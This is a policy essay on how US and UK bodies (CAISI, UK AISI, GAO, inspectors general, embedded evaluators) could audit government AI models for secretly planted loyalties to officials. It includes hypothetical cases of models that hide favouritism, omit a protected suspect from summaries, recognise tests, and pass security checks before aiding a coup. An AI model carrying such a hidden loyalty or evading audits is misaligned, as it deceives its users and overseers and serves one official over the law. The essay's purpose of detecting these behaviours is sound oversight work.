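Officials within the executive compete with one another, so some may have a motive to expose a hidden loyalty. An agency might gladly expose a model that favoured the head of a rival department, and a new administration would have good reason to look for a loyalty to the previous one. A loyalty to the sitting president would be harder to expose, because the heads of all these agencies answer to him, and an audit under his successor would come only after he had benefited.

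Access gives testers less power to shape a model than FAI suggests. CAISI is not publicly known to have more than query access, which lets testers influence a model through what they report but not alter its weights. Suppose a tester tells a developer that its model is unfair to the defense secretary, and the developer retrains the model to be kinder to the secretary. Neither may think of this as planting a loyalty, but if the developer does not disclose the change, its customers get a model with a hidden preference for one official. An intelligence agency that fine-tunes its own copy can alter the model directly, without the developer's help.

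FAI expects some developers to welcome outside audits, because a company under pressure could then truthfully reply that auditors would detect a hidden loyalty. At present that reply would often be untrue, given that auditors have missed many planted behaviours in published trials.

### The earlier work on coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, had already considered leaders who corrupt their own country's AI. People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems such as military robots, which could pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A few people could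 also gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons design and hacking. The report recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most advanced ones, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers.

FAI does not cite this work and takes its account of hidden objectives from Banerjee and Aarne. Most of its examples require much less capable AI. A model that could not command an army could still help an official by changing which policy option a staff member sees first, or by leaving the official's name out of an investigator's summaries.

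An audit for secret loyalties would also miss some of what the coup report describes. If a military system's written instructions required it to obey the president even when he broke the law, its loyalty would not be secret. A system that followed those instructions would also count as steerable under NSPM-11.

### Orders, anticipation and failure to look

A model could come to favour the officials in power because one of them ordered it, because the developer guessed what they wanted, or because an auditor failed to look for a loyalty that someone else had planted. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

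No public evidence shows that an American official has ordered a developer to implant a hidden loyalty. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials openly punished the company for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts. Anthropic sued, which shows that a developer can resist. An official who ordered a secret loyalty would also risk exposure, because any engineer who learned of the order could tell a journalist.

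FAI's historical example is the Biden White House, which pressed social media companies during the pandemic to remove posts it considered misinformation. Officials also talked publicly about antitrust scrutiny and changing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A district court and an appeals court found that this pressure was probably unconstitutional. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed those rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The case is reasonable evidence that officials will pressure technology companies, but it did not involve hidden changes to a product.

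Bias that a company introduces without being asked is harder to document because nobody has to write anything down. Dillingham and colleagues suggest that a company might do this if it expected faster approval or an advantage in winning a contract. Five Democratic senators raised a related concern in August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They said OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, and that developers might be "overcorrecting in the face of this black-box process". That restriction affected who could use the model rather than its outputs.

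Developers have a reason to guess which answers officials will consider accurate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that "isn't truth seeking and accurate are pretty harsh". If xAI's explanation of why Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's posts is right, the case suggests that a model can also learn to defer to a powerful person without an explicit instruction. But there is no public evidence that a developer has secretly trained a model to favour an incumbent official.

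The evidence that the government fails to examine models is much stronger. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on unbiased AI lets vendors evaluate their own models. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts. When a user reports a bad answer, the complaint often goes only to the vendor. The government has also said that its shared AI service, USAI.gov, has no guardrails beyond those the developers provide.

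Hickok's organisation was one of several that complained to the budget office about Grok, citing answers that promoted conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial. The administration kept expanding its use of the model. Hickok is a party to that dispute, and her examples show open bias rather than a secret loyalty. But officials who do not reassess a model after public complaints are unlikely to search it for favouritism that nobody has noticed, especially if the model favours them.

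### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in about three months. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign four days after he took charge. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to serve as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites reports that the White House had ousted both men. Other accounts describe Fall's departure only as a resignation, so the evidence of interference is stronger for Burns.

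In early June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed people cited by Hindustan Times. They also said White House officials had ordered the removal of CAISI's May announcement of new testing agreements, which was taken down without explanation. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the executive order had given CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

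CAISI did publish some assessments after that. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but quotes a market value from 17 July, so it must have come out later. On 23 July the American and British institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both reports examine Chinese models and use American ones only for comparison. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor had published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A federal agency can therefore read CAISI's recent findings about Chinese models, but not a comparable report on the American models it is more likely to buy.

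The subjects CAISI reports on have changed too. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its GLM-5.2 report covers only capabilities, agent security and safeguards. Khanna noted that the administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research such narratives and publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI may have run the tests and not published the results. FAI's premise about motive cannot explain the omission, since the executive has good reason to expose a model that favours Beijing.

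Members of both parties asked about the halt. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also noted that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In August, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter to justify by 1 September the directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the halt.

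CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

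Some people told the Associated Press that the change, by bringing CAISI closer to Trump, might give it more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had little influence on the Mythos and Fable decision when it was further from him. Kratsios, one of its new supervisors, already supports giving it more money, partly to recruit talented testers for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

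Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, whereas FAI worries that officials will protect themselves. If CAISI found that a model was loyal to a foreign state, reporting directly to the White House would get the warning quickly to people who could act on it. But if the model were loyal to someone in the White House, CAISI would be giving the evidence to that person's colleagues. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to establish who decided to suppress a finding, because the Commerce Department remains formally responsible.

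Cairncross's office also controls some of what outsiders can learn. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office declined to produce key documents about the voluntary scheme for testing models. In September, the office had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

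### UK AISI and its ministers

UK AISI has no founding statute, so ministers can move, merge or close it without a vote in Parliament. Its planned transfer from the science ministry to the centre of government would bring it closer to the prime minister, while CAISI's leaders are also moving closer to the president.

The government must generally choose civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions including some temporary posts. This makes it harder for a minister to install a friend as head of the institute, but ministers can have a say in senior appointments, and no law gives the director a protected term. The institute has had an interim director since September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. Her two jobs give the institute influence that CAISI lacks, but would put her in a difficult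 position if her staff suspected a model of favouring the prime minister.

UK AISI still publishes test results. In July 2026 it reported on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and cited some internal testing from 2025. But it has no legal duty to publish, and its staff work for ministers, so a minister could stop a report, although there is no public evidence that one has done so. By contrast, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, is accountable by law to Parliament rather than to ministers.

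Parliament has limited power to force answers. A select committee can invite the minister and the institute's director to give evidence, but officials speak on behalf of their ministers. The committee can request documents, though it cannot by itself compel a department to hand them over. The full House of Commons can demand them through a motion called a humble address, as it did in 2018 for legal advice on Brexit. Ministers released the full advice only after the House found them in contempt. That government had no majority of its own, and a government with a secure majority could normally defeat such a motion. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but its remit centres on the intelligence agencies, and the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its reports.

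UK AISI is better placed to test models for hidden loyalty to an American president, because it does not answer to that president. It would still need American developers to give it access to their models, and the British government might not want a public dispute with the American government.

### Safeguards and how they fail

A director with a fixed term would risk less by reporting an unwelcome finding, but only if the law also prevented early dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can end it early. Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. A court might strike down stronger protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal. CAISI's director has much less power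 than the head of that agency, so a court might uphold such protection for the CAISI post. A president can also leave a post without a permanent holder. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had gone all of Trump's second term without a Senate-confirmed director when he nominated one in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*.

Auditors could publish a list of people, such as the president, cabinet members and opposition leaders, and routinely test models for favouritism towards them, so that no test would imply an accusation. American agencies already have a legal reason to run these tests, because the budget office's memorandum requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". However, an official who knew he was on the list could have a model protect a relative's company instead. Auditors could publish only the categories and keep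 some names secret, but then outsiders could not tell whether they had tested the politically sensitive names.

Registering a test plan in advance would help stop officials from changing the standard after they see the results. The auditors write down the names and scenarios they will use, the number of runs, and how large a gap counts as a failure. They publish a checksum of the plan before testing and the plan itself afterwards, so that anyone can check that it hasn't changed. An official who disliked a 7-point gap in favour of the president could not then persuade them that only a 10-point gap mattered. A public register would also show which audits had started but never produced a report. Registration fails if the plan omits incumbents, or if officials classify the plan so that nobody can compare it with the checksum.

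A finding would be harder to suppress if two bodies tested models separately and answered to different people. Suppose a model is loyal to an American incumbent and each body independently has a 60% chance of detecting this. Suppose also that the incumbent's officials suppress 90% of such findings from bodies they control, and that a foreign government suppresses 20% of those from its own.

| Who tests the model | Chance that the loyalty becomes public |
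|---|---|
| One American body | 6% |
| Two American bodies, with the same officials deciding what to publish | 8% |
| One American and one foreign body, publishing separately | 51% |

These rates are invented to illustrate why a second body under the same officials adds so little. A second body also brings more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of clean models by mistake, together they will wrongly flag almost 10%. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published one set of findings, so that exercise was not an independent check. Using a foreign body also fails if the developer refuses it access, or if the corrupted version runs only on a classified American network.

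Lawmakers could also require auditors to send them every completed audit by a fixed date, including the names of any principals the auditors had decided not to test. The executive could still delay the report or keep it from the public. CyberScoop reports that in late October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden was still waiting for CISA to release a public version of a report on telecommunications security. He had blocked the previous nominee for CISA director partly to obtain it, and that nominee withdrew in April. Members of the minority party, such as Khanna when he wrote to Lutnick, cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue them from January 2027, but a majority from the president's party might choose not to read an embarrassing audit.

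## Auditors outside the agencies

Congress's auditor, GAO, does not answer to the president and can demand records from federal agencies. Most large agencies also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with similar powers. No public report shows that either has searched a model for a hidden loyalty, and neither has a settled right to a developer's model weights.

### What GAO can demand

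Every agency must give GAO's head, the comptroller general, the information he or she requires about its duties and activities, according to the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. If an agency holds back a record, GAO can escalate in three steps:

1. The comptroller general writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond and to explain any refusal.
2. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, it can report this to the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
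3. After another 20 days, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

An agency can therefore delay for at least 40 days before a lawsuit begins, longer than the 30 days that government testers may get with an unreleased model under the White House scheme. The president or the budget director can also block the suit by certifying that the record falls under an exemption for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Neither can delegate this decision, and Congress must receive a full explanation. A president could use this power to hide a model's loyalty to himself, but he or his budget director would have to give reasons in writing.

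GAO's auditors routinely interview officials, but this law gives them no power to compel testimony. It is also unclear how the law applies to AI models. If an agency runs a model on its own computers, GAO could argue that the model's weights are an agency record. The agency could reply that the right to inspect a record does not cover an audit, which involves running the model thousands of times and perhaps training copies of it.

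When an agency uses a model over the internet, the developer has the weights. GAO can subpoena a company's records only if a law or agreement already gives GAO a right to them. Standard federal contract clauses cover a contractor's "directly pertinent" records of transactions under the contract. Invoices clearly qualify, but a developer could argue that weights it trained a year before signing do not. An agency could avoid this dispute by naming the weights and training logs in the contract.

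The Government Accountability Office (GAO) must keep a record as confidential as the agency that provided it must, and GAO staff face the same penalties for leaks as that agency's staff. These rules should reassure a developer worried about trade secrets, though the law does not let GAO withhold information from Congress.

### Intelligence agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) cannot sue for or subpoena records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, the Director of National Intelligence writes, and can amend, the directive that governs GAO's access to intelligence agencies, in consultation with the comptroller general.

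*Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), issued by the director's office (ODNI), sets the rules for GAO's access. Agencies must normally cooperate, decide each request individually and look for alternatives before refusing. But they generally withhold information from reviews of "core" intelligence work, which includes collection, counterintelligence and analytical techniques. A tool that summarises intercepts would probably count as an analytical technique, so GAO could expect a refusal if it asked to examine the tool that protects one suspect. Agencies also may not give GAO information on sources and methods or covert action.

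GAO's staff need clearances to see secret material and accredited premises to keep it. An agency could offer a compromise, such as letting them watch the tool work on invented intercepts. The agency would have to justify a final refusal in writing, but GAO could do little to challenge it. The lawyer McClanahan, in testimony to a House subcommittee, quoted a complaint that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work for the intelligence committees.

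### What inspectors general can demand

Inspectors general can get records from their own agencies faster than GAO can. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they can see all the records available to the agency, with few exceptions, and do not have to wait 20 days for a reply. They can also subpoena documents and "other data in any medium" from companies. A model's weights are data, so an inspector general may have a better claim to them than GAO has, if the weights are necessary for the audit. A developer would probably contest the subpoena in court.

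The Defense Department's inspector general, unlike most, can force people outside the government to testify, which would help in questioning a contractor's engineers about access that nobody logged. However, the defense secretary may stop that office's audits to protect national security, as long as Congress receives an explanation. The heads of several other security and intelligence agencies have similar powers. An inspector general could therefore examine an intelligence tool that GAO never sees, but only if the agency head allowed the audit to continue.

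### How they audit AI now

GAO published an accountability framework for AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. The framework has four parts, each with recommended practices and questions for auditors to ask. The last column applies each part to a hidden loyalty.

| Part | What GAO wants agencies to do | Use in a loyalty audit |
|---|---|---|
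| Governance | Set up processes to manage and oversee the system | Find out who could change the model and who approved it |
| Data | Ensure that data sources and processing are reliable and representative | Trace the training examples and the documents a contractor added |
| Performance | Produce results that fit the programme's objectives | Run paired tests, if the auditors think of adding them |
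| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | Compare each update with the version that passed |

The section on data would help most, because it directs auditors to the material an attacker would poison. Ordinary performance measures would help least, because an intelligence tool that handles 99 suspects correctly and leaves out the hundredth could still score 99% against its objectives. Monitoring can also miss a loyalty that was there from the start, because the model's behaviour would not change.

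Recent audits have mostly examined how agencies manage AI. GAO analysed agencies' inventories and policies and interviewed officials for *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Eleven agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Officials described difficulties with federal rules, with technical resources and with keeping their own policies up to date.

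The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in January 2025 that the department had issued guidance and appointed a chief AI officer, but needed better ways to track its uses of AI and check that they followed the rules. A year later, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department had no formal way to track risks to patients from the AI chat tools its clinicians used. Clinicians could enter patients' information into these tools.

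These three reviews could show that an agency had bought a model without checking it, but none of them tested a model for hidden behaviour. GAO's 2026 review of DOT&E likewise examined a testing office rather than the systems it tests.

Both kinds of auditor could do more with records they can already request. Suppose an agency uses the intelligence tool on 100,000 documents a day for 250 days, and keeps every document and summary. As in the earlier example, the tool protects a suspect whose name appears in one document in 10,000, but leaves the name out of its summary only when the document concerns bribery, as 1% of them do. It would then omit the name from 25 of the year's 25 million summaries. If the normal omission rate is 5%, a tool without this loyalty would omit it from about one of those 25. A program that compared summaries with their sources, and counted omissions by name and subject,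 would find the pattern even if no one had guessed who the principal was.

This method also avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, because the tool did the work for real users. It would work less well if the tool kept the name but made the evidence sound weaker, and it would fail if the agency had deleted the originals. At an intelligence agency, the inspector general would be the most likely to get such records, since the agency would probably refuse GAO.

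### Skills and equipment

GAO has a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 employees, according to the Associated Press report *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, published by WFTV. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, whose scientists and engineers assess new technologies for Congress. The agency's Innovation Lab builds data and AI tools, mainly for GAO auditors. People who can build those tools could probably run paired tests, but there is little public evidence that GAO employs researchers who study a model's activations.

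GAO has also found that the rest of the government has too few such people, and it has treated gaps in federal science and technology skills as a high-risk problem since 2001.

Some inspectors general have data-science units too. The best known grew out of the committee that oversees pandemic spending, and matches large sets of records to find fraudulent claims. Its analysts would be well suited to comparing millions of summaries with their sources, but they would need help to search a model's weights. A single inspector general could hardly justify a permanent team for that work, but several could share one, as they did for pandemic fraud.

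Money would be less of an obstacle for GAO than for CAISI. The $13 million a year estimated earlier for 37 auditors is about 1.4% of GAO's budget. That estimate excludes secure computers large enough for a frontier model, which GAO would have to buy or borrow. If GAO borrowed them from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, the body being audited could delay the work.

### The dismissals of January 2025

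Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, and the president can remove those he appoints. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 of them, including all but two of those at cabinet departments. Eight later sued, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. Each of the eight had received the same two-sentence e-mail citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

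Congress had tried to make such dismissals harder. After Trump removed inspectors general in his first term for "loss of confidence", it changed the law in 2022 to require 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Law & Crime). In September 2025, District Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken this law, but she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). She reasoned that he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). She postponed ruling on their other claims until the Supreme Court decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

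In that decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that Congress could not require the president to have a good reason for dismissing the commission's members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. The ruling did not concern inspectors general, and requiring a president to give notice is less restrictive than requiring a good reason. But the ruling makes any stronger protection for inspectors general harder to defend.

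An inspector general who suspected a model of favouring the president could lose the job before finishing the audit. The risk is smaller if the model is suspected of favouring a foreign state or a contractor, because the president would have less reason to intervene.

### Who leads GAO

The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. By law, the outgoing comptroller general alone chooses an acting replacement, with no say from the president, according to *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office*, by CREW, a group that campaigns on government ethics. Gene Dodaro chose Orice Williams Brown, who has led GAO since he retired on 30 December 2025.

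The president does nominate GAO's permanent head. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget. GAO has repeatedly found the budget office's spending freezes unlawful, and the office's director, Russell Vought, once said that GAO "shouldn't exist". Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, told Ueland that the budget office had refused to cooperate with GAO's audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* calls such refusals a common tactic across the administration. GAO may therefore struggle to get records it has a legal right to see.

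Ueland promised to be nonpartisan. His critics also object to how he was chosen. A commission of ten members of Congress normally sends the president at least three names, and two former comptrollers general say the law requires this. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure about its spirit. More than 20 former inspectors general and 540 former GAO employees have written to oppose the nomination or the process behind it.

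A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO by eight votes to seven on 1 December (FedScoop, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate still has to vote. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Republican senator Thom Tillis has kept Ueland out of a group vote on several nominees, so Ueland's supporters may run out of time before Democrats take control in January.

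The 15-year term would make it hard to punish a comptroller general for conducting an unwelcome audit or for avoiding one. If the Senate confirms Ueland in December 2026, his term will run until 2041, through at least three presidential elections.

### A model auditor for Congress

FAI proposed a congressional auditor because it does not expect the executive to look for loyalties to itself. The two versions of its essay differ on which body should do the auditing. One suggests GAO or a new body similarly insulated from the executive. In the other, Dillingham and colleagues suggest an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until it lost its funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office.

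Both versions would give the auditor legal authority to test the models that the government uses, including ordinary commercial products, and have it report to Congress and, where possible, the public. It would need much more than a legal mandate:

| Requirement | GAO today | A revived Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Yes | Yes, but Congress would have to fund it |
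| Leadership that both parties accept | In dispute | A board with equal numbers from each party |
| Agency records | A right that it can enforce in court, with exceptions | Would need new powers to match GAO's |
| A developer's weights and training records | Only if a law or contract provides them | The same |
| AI researchers | Few public signs of them | None; its old staff wrote studies |
| Secure computers for large models | No public sign of them | None |
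| Intelligence tools | At the intelligence agencies' discretion | Would need a new arrangement |

GAO could start sooner, since it already has lawyers, auditors and experience with classified programmes. A revived office would begin with no staff, but its evenly divided board would make it harder for one party to control. The board could deadlock over whether to investigate a sitting president, so its rules should let either party's members start an audit.

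The main constitutional objection is that an auditor for Congress cannot also act as a regulator. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the comptroller general set binding budget cuts, reasoning that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. A congressional auditor could therefore test a model and report any hidden loyalty it finds, but probably could not order an agency to stop using the model.

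Moving the auditor into the executive branch would solve that problem but make it harder to keep the auditor independent. In *Slaughter*, the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. If the auditor could make developers withdraw their models, the president would probably have to be able to dismiss its leaders. Congress may therefore be unable to create an auditor that is both independent and able to give orders.

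Congress could require agencies to wait for an auditor's report before using a model for sensitive work, but leave them free to use it whatever the report says. The Pentagon already has to wait for DOT&E's report before it expands production of a major weapon. The law would need a deadline for the report, because an auditor who could delay it indefinitely would in effect have a veto.

One practical objection is that an auditor for Congress has little reason to look for a model's loyalty to a powerful committee chair, so its list of principals (the people a model might secretly serve) should include members of Congress. Another is that the developer would have to trust one more organisation with its weights. FAI wants the auditor to establish that models are loyal to the law and the Constitution above any official. Nobody can test that directly, but auditors can check whether a model judges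 the same unlawful order differently depending on which official gives it.

### Auditors whom the developers hire

FAI suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models without waiting for Congress, since congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. Once such audits are routine, a developer or an official who shut the researchers out would attract attention. Researchers with an ordinary account could run paired tests for favouritism towards members of Congress, but they would not see the weights or the versions built for the Pentagon.

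In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator who worked at a developer every day could talk to its engineers and watch a model being trained. The evaluator could also record checksums of the training data and keep them outside the company, which government testers with a few weeks' access to a finished model cannot do.

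The White House accord of 29 September requires less, because external auditors only have to assess the companies' controls. An auditor might find that one employee could change training data without approval, but would have no duty to test the model for hidden loyalties. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

The value of these arrangements depends on who controls the auditor.

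| Auditor | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The president nominates its head and the Senate confirms | Congress | Congress |
| A cabinet department's inspector general | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | Congress | The president |
| An embedded evaluator | The developer, unless it agrees to let someone else choose | Probably the developer or the evaluator's donors | The developer can end its access |
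| An external auditor under the accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| An independent researcher | Nobody | Usually donors or a university | Nobody, but the developer can close the account |

Private auditors have no reason to protect the president, though their clients may be afraid to offend him. Auditors are in a weak position when the model's hidden loyalty is to the developer or its chief executive. An auditor that reported its suspicion to the company could lose access to the model the same day, and other developers might hesitate to hire an auditor that had accused a client.

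Payment by the company matters less if the company cannot dismiss the examiner. National banks pay fees that fund the federal examiners working inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot replace an examiner it dislikes. Developers could copy part of this arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign evaluators for fixed terms. The contract should also let evaluators report a suspected loyalty directly to GAO or the customer's inspector general, and require the developer to announce any early dismissal of an evaluator.

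Even a well-protected evaluator would not see what a contractor adds to a model at the agency. Inspectors general already have access to the agency, and they could use an embedded evaluator's records to find out whether a fault was in the model before the contractor received it.
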